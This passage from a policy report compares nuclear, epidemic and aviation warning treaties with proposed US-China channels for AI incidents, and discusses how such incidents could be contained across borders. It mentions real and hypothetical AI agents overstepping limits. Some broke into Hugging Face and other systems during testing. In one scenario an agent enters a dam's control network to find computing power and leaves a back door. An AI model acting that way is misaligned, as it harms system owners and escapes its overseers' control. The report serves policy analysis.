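Gomez and colleagues leave open who should decide which incidents need an international response, but they point out that developers usually see the danger first and have the least incentive to report it. A single developer also cannot tell whether the same behaviour is appearing at its rivals, so someone with access to several companies' reports has to look for patterns. The health-service rule is a sensible model. A hospital raises the alarm itself, but it cannot downgrade an incident until the body that commissions its services agrees. An AI developer could likewise send the first warning on suspicion alone,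 and a public authority could decide when to withdraw it.

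## Duties to warn other countries of nuclear accidents and epidemics

Governments already have legal duties to warn each other about nuclear accidents and epidemics that could cross borders. Both sets of rules took their present form after a government kept quiet about a disaster. Gomez and colleagues borrowed from both for their AI escalation criteria. The nuclear rules rely almost entirely on the country that had the accident to report it, while the health rules also let an international body ask questions when it hears about an outbreak from another source.

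### How Sweden discovered Chernobyl

A reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet authorities evacuated the nearest town on the afternoon of 27 April but did not tell other countries.

Sweden found out about the Chernobyl accident on 28 April, when a monitor at its Forsmark power station detected radioactivity on morning-shift workers. The station evacuated part of its site, presumably because staff suspected their own reactor. But *Monitoring the fallout*, by Jensen and Lindhe, recounts that other instruments soon detected raised levels all along the Swedish east coast. Early measurements by a defence research institute showed that the material came from a reactor rather than a bomb, and weather data traced the air back towards Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. The Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden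 than Chernobyl, was suspected first.

The first readings reached Sweden's radiation protection institute (SSI) at about 10 a.m., according to SSI's *Chernobyl* (1986), and a task force met half an hour later. Sweden informed its scientific attaché in Moscow and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Nuclear Engineering International reports. The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident that evening, according to SGU's *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, more than two and a half days after the explosion.

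The delay mattered because some protective measures work only when used early. Iodine tablets stop the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine, but people need to take them before the cloud arrives or within hours afterward. Poland began giving iodine to children on 29 April, after its own instruments had detected the fallout, and eventually treated more than 10 million of them.

Sweden could detect the accident without Soviet help because radioactive material drifts across borders and anyone with the right instrument can measure it. Sweden was also well equipped because it had set up about 25 stations in the late 1950s to measure fallout from nuclear weapons tests.

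### The two nuclear conventions

Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, states meeting at the IAEA in Vienna adopted two treaties. The first, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), as reproduced by the Centre for International Law, applies only if radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape, and has crossed or could cross a border in a way that could affect safety in another country. If a reactor core melted inside an intact containment building, the government might have no duty to tell anyone, even though other countries with the same reactor design would want to know.

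A government whose accident meets both conditions must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every country that the release might physically affect. The first message gives the nature, time and place of the accident. The government must then send what it knows about the cause, the contents of the release, the weather and its own protective measures, and keep this information up to date. The IAEA passes on the warning and keeps a list of national contact points, which must be available at all times.

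The convention leaves a good deal to the government that gives the warning:

- It judges for itself whether the release could affect safety in another country.
- It decides how quickly to act, since "forthwith" does not set a number of hours.
- It can warn its neighbours directly or leave this to the IAEA, which may take longer.
- It can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The lawyer Berthold Moser, in an analysis that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) republished, calls this a regrettable omission and explains that nuclear-armed states would not accept international rules on their weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers have said they would report such accidents voluntarily.
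- When it joins, it can opt out of arbitration and of the International Court of Justice. Several states did so.

Nobody checks whether a government has met its duty to warn other countries of a nuclear accident. Only a party affected by the accident can ask for more information, and the reply need only be as prompt as is "reasonably practicable". The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, including four international organisations and all the major nuclear powers, but not North Korea.

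The record since then is mixed. Japan informed the IAEA on the day the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, but South Korea complained the next month that Japan had not warned it before releasing contaminated water into the sea. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, at levels too low to harm people there, but no government reported an accident. A large group of scientists led by Olivier Masson concluded in 2019 that the most likely source was the Mayak reprocessing plant in Russia. Russia denied this, and European governments had no practical way to make it explain what had happened.

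The other treaty, the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), lets a country ask any other party for experts, equipment or medical treatment, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident happened elsewhere. The country it asks must reply promptly but may refuse. Most of the text settles matters that would otherwise take days to negotiate in an emergency. For instance, the country receiving help directs the work on its territory. Unless the two countries agree otherwise, it cannot sue the helpers for damage they cause, except in cases of wilful misconduct. It also gives them immunity from arrest for acts performed on duty. Countries may opt out of the rules on immunity and liability when they join.

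### SARS and the International Health Regulations

In November 2002 a new and often fatal lung disease, later called SARS, appeared in Guangdong province in southern China. The International Health Regulations then in force dated from 1969 and required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report it. After the World Health Organization (WHO) heard rumours and asked about them, China reported 305 cases and five deaths on 11 February 2003.

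Ten days later an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the SARS virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. Beijing officials understated the number of cases in the city until Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, alerted journalists in April. The disease killed 774 people before health authorities contained it in July.

WHO's members had been discussing new regulations since 1995, and SARS helped them reach agreement. They adopted the International Health Regulations (2005) two years after the outbreak. Governments now have to assess any event that might spread illness internationally, including a chemical or radioactive leak, instead of working from a short list of diseases.

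Annex 2 of the Regulations contains the decision instrument, a flow chart for this assessment. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the current version. A government must always notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. For diseases known to spread fast, such as cholera and Ebola, and for any other event of potential international concern, officials ask four questions:

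1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If officials answer yes to at least two of the questions, the government must notify WHO. Otherwise, officials reassess when they learn more. Suppose a hospital has six patients with severe pneumonia, and no laboratory can identify the cause. The illness is serious and unexpected, so the government must report it even if nobody yet knows whether it is contagious.

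Under the fourth question, the prospect of a trade ban is a reason to report, but a government that expects a ban has the most to lose by reporting.

The government must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing its assessment, not of the first case. Under a separate annex, national authorities should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. Together, these rules allow about three days after a report reaches the national level, but they don't limit how long it can take to get there from a village clinic.

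A government may also want approval from senior officials before it sends a notification. In Britain, the office that deals with WHO seeks approval from the health department even for a confirmed case of a disease that must always be reported, according to the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. If the office strongly suspects such a case but has no laboratory result, it may discuss the case with WHO informally.

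Officials do not always agree on which events to report. In 2009, researchers asked the national offices responsible for notification whether they would report ten fictitious events, and about three-quarters replied. Median agreement was 80% for the six events that most offices would have reported, but 55% for the other four.

The most important difference from the nuclear convention is that WHO can act on reports from doctors, journalists or other countries without waiting for the government concerned to report. It can ask that government to verify them, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours. In an average month, according to WHO (2023), this screening finds about 1,000 relevant signals, of which about 40 go to its emergency programme. But WHO cannot enter a country without permission. If a government refuses its help, WHO can at most share what it knows with other countries.

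### Ebola and COVID-19

When Ebola broke out in Guinea in December 2013, it was already on the list of diseases that officials must put through the four questions. But Guinea did not report the outbreak to WHO until March 2014. Local health workers did not recognise the disease because West Africa had hardly any experience of it, so the delay seems to have been mainly a failure of detection.

The months it then took to organise an adequate response are harder to excuse. The virus spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières said the epidemic was out of control. WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, almost five months after Guinea's report. Internal documents obtained by the Associated Press showed that WHO officials had worried about angering the affected governments and harming their economies. More than 11,000 people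 died in the epidemic.

Information about COVID-19 was slow to leave Wuhan. By late December 2019, doctors there had seen a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases, for which the answer to the first two questions in Annex 2 would have been yes. WHO learned of the cluster on 31 December from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website and an online disease bulletin, not from a formal notification. It asked China for verification the next day and received details of 44 patients on 3 January. That day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat.

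China publicly confirmed on 20 January 2020 that the COVID-19 virus spread between people. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January, a week after its advisers had failed to agree on whether it should. In its 2021 review, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response thought WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January. It also found that many countries waited to see what would happen even after the declaration.

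The Regulations had some effect. WHO's monitoring found the Wuhan notice on the day it appeared, and WHO told the world about the outbreak within days. But WHO depended on China for almost everything else, including the evidence on how the virus spread.

### The 2024 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members revised the Regulations in June 2024. They created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and Annex 2 now specifically mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause. If a government refuses help in a sufficiently dangerous outbreak, WHO "should" now share its information with other countries; the earlier wording was "may". Governments also "should" consult WHO about events they do not yet have enough information to assess.

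These changes to the duty to warn are modest. According to a compilation by WHO (2023), the United States, India and New Zealand had proposed requiring national authorities to finish assessing an event within 48 hours of hearing about it, and Russia and Malaysia had proposed something similar. The adopted article on notification does not include that deadline, and WHO still cannot investigate on site without consent.

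The amendments came into force in September 2025 for most countries, and a year later for those that had rejected an earlier change to the timetable. A country can opt out by objecting in time, as the United States did in July 2025.

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign or ratify it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies develop from them. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. Negotiators missed their May 2026 target for the annex (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026), and in November 2026 they were aiming for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

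The dispute is about what a country gets in return for sharing pathogen samples and genetic sequences. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want companies to have anonymous access to the sequences. But it is hard to make a company share a vaccine if nobody knows it used the sequence. A similar concern led Indonesia to stop sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories in 2007, after it learned that a company was using them to make a vaccine Indonesians might not be able to afford.

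### Why governments stay silent

A country that reports an outbreak can lose a great deal of money. A plague outbreak in the Indian city of Surat in 1994 killed fewer than 60 people, but other countries cancelled flights and blocked Indian goods, which by some estimates cost India about $2 billion. South Africa announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, soon after its scientists identified it. Within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa, and the South African government complained that they were punishing it for good science.

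A simple calculation shows when silence might look attractive. Let C be the cost of the restrictions that follow a report, S the extra cost if outsiders catch the government hiding the outbreak, and q the chance that they do. Reporting costs C, while silence costs q × (C + S) on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper if:

q > C / (C + S)

Suppose reporting an outbreak costs a government $1 billion (C), and being caught hiding it adds another $500 million (S). A government that cares only about these costs will report if it thinks the chance of discovery is above two-thirds. If reporting also brings in foreign help worth $250 million, the net cost of reporting falls to $750 million and the threshold falls to 50%. This suggests why independent detection and the promise of assistance both make governments more likely to report. The calculation leaves out the damage a hidden outbreak does at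 home, which is often the best reason to report it.

Embarrassment is harder to measure in money. Soviet leaders had presented nuclear power as a triumph of Soviet engineering, and they did not want to discuss the design faults in Chernobyl's reactor.

Sometimes the national government does not know either, because local officials who fear for their jobs withhold the news. Managers at Chernobyl at first told the Soviet government that the reactor was intact. After SARS, China built a computer system through which hospitals could report unusual infections directly to the central government, but in December 2019 hospitals in Wuhan deferred to local health officials, who wanted to approve the reports first. An international deadline for national governments to report does little to help when local officials have not informed them.

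### How aviation separates safety from blame

Civil aviation reduces the embarrassment by keeping accident investigations separate from decisions about blame and liability. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the rules for these investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flight. Under these rules, an investigation's only purpose is to prevent future accidents. Police and courts can still pursue a case, but they must do so separately, and the rules restrict their use of cockpit recordings and witness statements.

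The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation. It must quickly notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft, and each can send a representative with access to the evidence. Investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days and try to publish a final one within a year. They also investigate serious incidents in which nobody was hurt, so airlines can learn from near misses.

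This system spreads warnings quickly, but a warning does not guarantee the right response. Within ten days of a Boeing 737 MAX crash in Indonesia in October 2018, Boeing and the American regulator had warned airlines around the world about faulty sensor readings. Airlines kept flying the model, and in March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a similar fault, killing 157 people.

The rules also work less well when a government caused the crash. In January 2020 Iran's armed forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, and Iran denied it for three days. Iran was also in charge of the investigation because the aircraft came down on its territory.

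Health authorities could copy aviation's separation of safety from blame, which might encourage doctors and local officials to speak up. It would do less to protect a country from trade losses. Other countries may close their borders to everyone who lives there after a single outbreak, whereas they rarely ban all of a nation's airlines after one crash.

### When warning duties have worked

Governments have been most forthcoming when they expected others to find out anyway. The Soviet Union said nothing about Chernobyl for two days, then admitted the accident within hours of Sweden's enquiries. Airline crashes are also hard to hide. But detection alone is not enough, as Russia never accepted responsibility for the ruthenium detected across Europe in 2017. Countries are also more likely to report a danger if the people who first see it can do so safely, the rules make clear what must be reported,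 and reporting brings help rather than only penalties. South Africa reported Omicron despite the likely penalties, which suggests that a country with independent scientists may report a danger even against its immediate interests.

Outsiders would find many AI failures harder to detect than a reactor explosion. Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself, much as Sweden noticed the fallout, but it could not tell whose agents were responsible until OpenAI made the connection. Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare breach. If a model showed a dangerous ability in an internal test, or a thief secretly copied its weights, other countries might have nothing to measure, and q in the calculation above would be close to zero.

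A government might also not know about an AI incident that it had a duty to warn other countries about. The Soviet state owned Chernobyl, and hospitals usually report infections to a public authority, but the records of what an AI agent did belong to a private company. Even if a treaty had obliged the US government to warn Australia about the Medicare breach in August 2026, it would have had nothing to pass on unless OpenAI had told it first.

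## Warning channels between rival governments

Australia heard about the Medicare breach from OpenAI and had little reason to suspect an attack by an ally. A rival government would have more reason for suspicion. If an American company's agent got into the control system of a Chinese dam, officials in Beijing would have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether this was sabotage or a test gone wrong. They would want to ask Washington and would need some reason to believe the answer.

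### Accident or attack?

The victim of an intrusion can often see what the intruder did but not why, as Hugging Face found in July. An AI agent with a harmless task can behave just like a spy, as OpenAI's agents did when they were only trying to pass a test.

Governments have good reason to suspect that a rival is behind an intrusion, because they deliberately break into each other's networks. In 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese state, had hidden inside American power, water and transport systems. China has accused the US National Security Agency of similar intrusions.

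Experts in the United States and China worry that either government could misread the other's intentions. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, warns that governments that already distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

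Al-Sayed (2026) describes the most dangerous case in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists. An AI agent could break into one of the military networks that handle both conventional and nuclear communications, and appear to be attacking a country's nuclear forces. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks with very serious consequences, which Al-Sayed thinks may include cyber attacks.

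A government could also attack on purpose and then use the warning channel to falsely blame a runaway AI agent.

### What the governments would have to settle

Analysts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, have different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

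If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead of Hugging Face, the incident would have met Triolo's test but probably not Chan's. Chan's threshold would limit the number of messages, but the risk of misreading an intrusion is greatest in the first hours, before anyone knows how much harm it will do. A low threshold would make sense for messages between technical staff, with a much higher one for alerting a president.

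The governments also need to decide which of them should handle an incident. Suppose a criminal downloads an American open-weight model and runs it on servers in Shanghai to attack a hospital in Ohio. The American developer can do nothing about that copy, but the Chinese police can switch off the servers. The warning should therefore go to the government that can stop the attack, whatever the developer's nationality.

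That government may not know anything about the agent. Triolo argues that both countries need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before they can agree on when to tell each other. Al-Sayed goes further and considers a channel on the nuclear model pointless unless states regulate AI companies. Governments own the missiles whose tests they announce, but private companies do the most advanced AI research. The US government only encourages these companies to share their models with it, and some of this year's intrusions became known only because the companies reported themselves. Reports made under state laws such as California's might not reach the federal officials who talk to Beijing.

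Calling such a channel "pointless" may be too strong. Even if Washington had heard nothing, it would learn from Beijing's message that something was wrong, and it could call the few American companies whose models were capable of such an attack. But it would then depend on those companies' goodwill and on whether they knew what their own agents were doing. Al-Sayed also objects that talks between governments could draw attention away from the developer responsible for the failure.

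A warning channel also needs staff at each end. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the two countries' earlier AI talks, and China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side. Diplomats probably can't read the server log that comes with a message about an intrusion, and the engineers who can read it have no authority to make promises.

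Warning a rival government quickly is difficult because an AI agent can do a lot of damage before anyone understands what it is doing. After the July break-in, OpenAI and METR did not publish their explanations until August, so a short deadline for a full explanation would force governments to guess. They could instead require an acknowledgement within half an hour and an update every few hours, even if there is nothing new to report. Without an update, the other side might take silence as a sign of guilt.

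Finally, the sender has to offer some proof. The agent's commands and written reasoning would be the most informative evidence, but they might reveal a company's trade secrets or show a rival state how to break into other systems. Triolo thinks a channel's durability would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

On 26 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent President John F. Kennedy a long letter proposing a way to end it. American officials needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode the letter. Before Kennedy had replied, Khrushchev sent a second message with tougher terms. The Soviet ambassador in Washington was sending urgent reports home by commercial telegram, which a messenger collected by bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles, he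 had his reply read out on Radio Moscow to save time.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line in June 1963, and it opened on 30 August. It was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone many people imagine. Each government wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate the message properly and think before replying. Operators tested the line every hour, so both sides could be fairly sure it would work in an emergency.

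President Lyndon Johnson used the Washington–Moscow hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, he told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying to the area only to investigate. Soviet forces might otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war. They could check his claim by watching where the aircraft went. It would be much harder to check a claim about an AI agent's purpose.

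In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union, which already had a hotline, agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. This is probably the closest nuclear precedent for warning a rival about a runaway AI agent, because it covers accidents and applies even when the cause is unknown.

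### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The hotline was for leaders in a crisis. For routine messages, the two governments agreed in 1987 to set up a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital. The centers opened in 1988. The American one is in the State Department and has staff on duty day and night.

The centers mostly exchange short messages in a fixed format. For example, at least 24 hours before a test of a long-range missile, one side tells the other the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warhead should land. The officer who receives the message does not have to interpret a diplomat's prose and can easily see if a field is missing. Al-Sayed thinks a similar format for AI could help even before the first emergency, because the governments would have to work out the technical and organisational details to write it.

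Routine use also keeps a channel working. By early 2023 the United States and Russia had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START, a treaty limiting their nuclear weapons. Russia then suspended its participation and stopped sending them, though it said it would continue to announce missile launches under an older agreement.

The centers have already handled a dispute about hacking. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use them for messages about cyber incidents, and on 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used them to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election. Russia confirmed that it had received the message but denied the accusation after the election, so the channel delivered the warning without securing an honest answer.

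### When Beijing did not answer

The record between the United States and China is worse, because several American calls did not get through to anyone who would talk.

In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Bill Clinton tried to call Chinese President Jiang Zemin on a direct line the two countries had set up the year before, but Jiang did not speak to him for a week. The United States apologized and said the bombing was an accident, caused by its intelligence service misidentifying the building. In June it sent an envoy to Beijing to explain the mistakes in detail, but China rejected the explanation as unconvincing.

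In April 2001 an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The fighter's pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing at a Chinese base. For about half a day, American diplomats could not get senior Chinese officials to return their calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, defence secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China's defence ministry refused, saying the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

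Officials in Beijing may have stayed silent because the leadership had not yet decided what to say and nobody below it wanted to speak first. China also breaks off contact in protest. UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda* reports that talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, a 1998 deal on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air, stopped in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. They did not resume until April 2024.

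Even so, Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from these maritime talks. They argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find it useful. The maritime talks did survive a 20-month break, which counts in their favour. But an AI agent that got into a Chinese dam during such a break could do damage before the next meeting, so both governments would need to agree to keep answering an emergency line even when they have suspended everything else.

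### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington, mainly because of how they were staffed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

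President Trump revived the idea when he visited Beijing in May 2026. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the countries would set up a "protocol" on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), mentioned a dialogue between the governments but no protocol.

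The two presidents met again in Washington in September. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents this alongside a nearly identical statement from China's State Council, which puts the next exchange "in November". According to the text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House also claimed that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese statement calls the technology AI.

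Both statements left out details that matter more than their difference in vocabulary. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other.

Bessent said earlier in November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Such an exchange could prevent some accidents, but it would not cover how a duty officer should respond to one.

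Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told the summit that AI was almost completely good but needed watching, and that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian article from the day of the meeting, reported that the two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel.

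The next day, only the American side gave more details. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) noted that he did not say what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported that he also said "Whoever wins SI wins" at the same press conference.

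VOA reported that none of the written statements from the talks mentions the military understanding. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. If one approval is enough, a human could authorise a campaign and leave the AI to choose targets for days without breaking the rule. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how it would be monitored.

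### What exists at the end of November

| Arrangement | What the governments have agreed | What operates |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | To exchange views on risks and benefits, with a meeting due in November | The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen |
| AI incident channel | To set one up | No public sign that it is open |
| Human control of nuclear weapons use | Both presidents affirmed it in 2024 | No known checks |
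| Human control of major military operations | An unwritten understanding, according to Bessent | No published rules or checks |
| Joint guardrails on AI | Trump says that he and Xi will set some | No published details |
| Military crisis communication group | To discuss how to avoid miscalculation | Met on 2 and 3 November |
| Military maritime talks | To reduce accidents at sea and in the air | Met from 18 to 20 November |

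Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes both military meetings. These meetings already bring officers from the two countries together, so they could be a sensible place to rehearse for an AI emergency. But the people who understand a runaway commercial agent work for its developer, not for the armed forces that these meetings connect.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each worries about helping the other. Chan is a little more hopeful about talks because he thinks Trump is more willing to hold them when he is confident in the American lead. Chan still considers an AI arms control treaty very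 unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Events around the Shenzhen meeting support McGuire's view. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A warning channel may still be one of the easier things to agree on, since neither side has to slow down or give up chips to answer a message. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

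### How an exchange might go

Suppose both governments have opened the channel by January 2027. On a Saturday afternoon in China, when it is 1.10 a.m. in Washington, an American developer's agent gets into a dam's control network while looking for extra computing power during a test. Two hours later the dam's engineers notice new administrator accounts and trace the traffic to rented servers in Oregon.

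The engineers tell the provincial government. The warning could stall here, because local officials may want to find out who left the network exposed before they tell Beijing. Suppose they don't wait, and at 4 a.m. Washington time Beijing sends a message with five fields:

- Time: the intrusion began at 2.10 p.m. Beijing time and is continuing.
- System: the control network of a dam.
- Evidence: three server addresses and the names of the new accounts.
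- Effect: the floodgates are working normally.
- Request: stop the intrusion and identify who is responsible.

China's security services might object to the second field, since it reveals to a rival that a dam is vulnerable. Beijing could leave it out and still send the server addresses that Washington needs.

The American duty officer acknowledges the message within ten minutes but does not know whose agent it is. The officer calls the cloud company that owns the servers. Its lawyers may want a legal order before they name a customer, and the customer may be a contractor that runs tests for several developers. At 6 a.m. the duty officer finally reaches the right developer's on-call engineer, who stops the test. Washington tells Beijing that a private company caused the intrusion by accident and asks Beijing to confirm that the traffic has ended.

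The traffic has ended, so Beijing knows that Washington has reached whoever controlled the agent. But a military hacker could also have stopped on command. Suppose Chinese officials began by thinking that an attack and an accident were equally likely. They expect a government to say "it was an accident" after 90% of real accidents, and also after 60% of deliberate attacks, because an attacker has every reason to say the same thing. The probability of an attack, given the American message, is:

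(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%

The message has reduced their suspicion only from 50% to 40%. Washington could reassure them more by also revealing a back door (a hidden way in) that the agent had left and the Chinese engineers had not found. An attacker would normally want to keep this secret. If only 10% of attackers would reveal it, compared with 90% of governments reporting a real accident, the same calculation lowers the probability of an attack to 10%. The numbers are invented, but evidence should generally be more convincing when an attacker would lose something by providing it.

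Washington may hesitate to send the warning. The back door might use a flaw that also exists in American dams, or that American intelligence agencies use themselves. The developer may refuse to release the agent's written reasoning. Beijing could also ask whether the developer works for the American military, and the truthful answer might well be yes, because in 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

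Beijing might then say nothing, as it did in 2001, while its leaders decided what to believe. Washington would not know whether they had accepted the explanation or were preparing to retaliate.

All of this assumes that the developer can find the right test on a Saturday morning. If the developer took as long as OpenAI did to trace the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, US officials would have to keep telling China that they did not know, and Chinese officials would have to decide how long to believe them.

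## Containing a failure that has crossed borders

Even if Beijing accepts Washington's explanation for the intrusion at the dam, somebody still has to remove what the agent left behind, repair the dam's network and find out what else the agent got into. The affected machines may be in several countries, and no company or government has the right to enter them all.

### Who can take each step

An American developer's agent might run on rented servers in Ireland, break into a hospital group's systems in Brazil, and leave some of its tools on an office computer in Vietnam.

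The first step is to confirm the cause. The hospital and the developer each hold part of the evidence, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did in July. Either can share its records voluntarily, and outside experts can check them. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its account of what its models did inside Hugging Face. If the developer refuses, Brazilian police cannot search its offices themselves and have to ask the American authorities, which often takes months. Under the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty with about 80 parties, police can at least ask another country to preserve data immediately, but neither China nor Russia has joined. An AI safety institute could test whether the model repeats the behaviour, if the developer gives it access.

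The search for other victims begins with the developer's logs, which should show the outside addresses the agent contacted. After the July break-in, OpenAI found that its agents had also used public code-sharing and screenshot websites, but had not broken into them. The Irish cloud provider can see where its rented servers sent traffic. Vietnam's national cyber emergency team can try to identify the owner of the office computer and call them. But examining the machine usually requires the owner's consent or police with legal authority.

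Next, someone has to cut off the agent's computing power and network access. The developer can stop the agent, and the cloud provider can suspend the account under its contract, probably much faster than a court could order it to. Irish police could seize the servers with a warrant. National emergency teams mostly advise and coordinate. The American cyber agency CISA, for example, can issue emergency directives only to civilian federal agencies. This step needs the most coordination, because agents on one server can keep running after another server is shut down, and engineers who wipe a machine too early destroy evidence.

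Patching is slower but legally simpler, because the software's maker can release a fix and users can install it without anyone else's permission. Emergency teams can urge users to install it quickly, though they may withhold details of the flaw until the fix is ready so that criminals don't learn of it first.

Each owner then decides when to restore its own systems. Before reconnecting, the hospital has to replace stolen passwords and check that its backups are clean. A company that supplies software to others also has to check what it distributes. Hugging Face verified that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes, which customers in any country might have installed.

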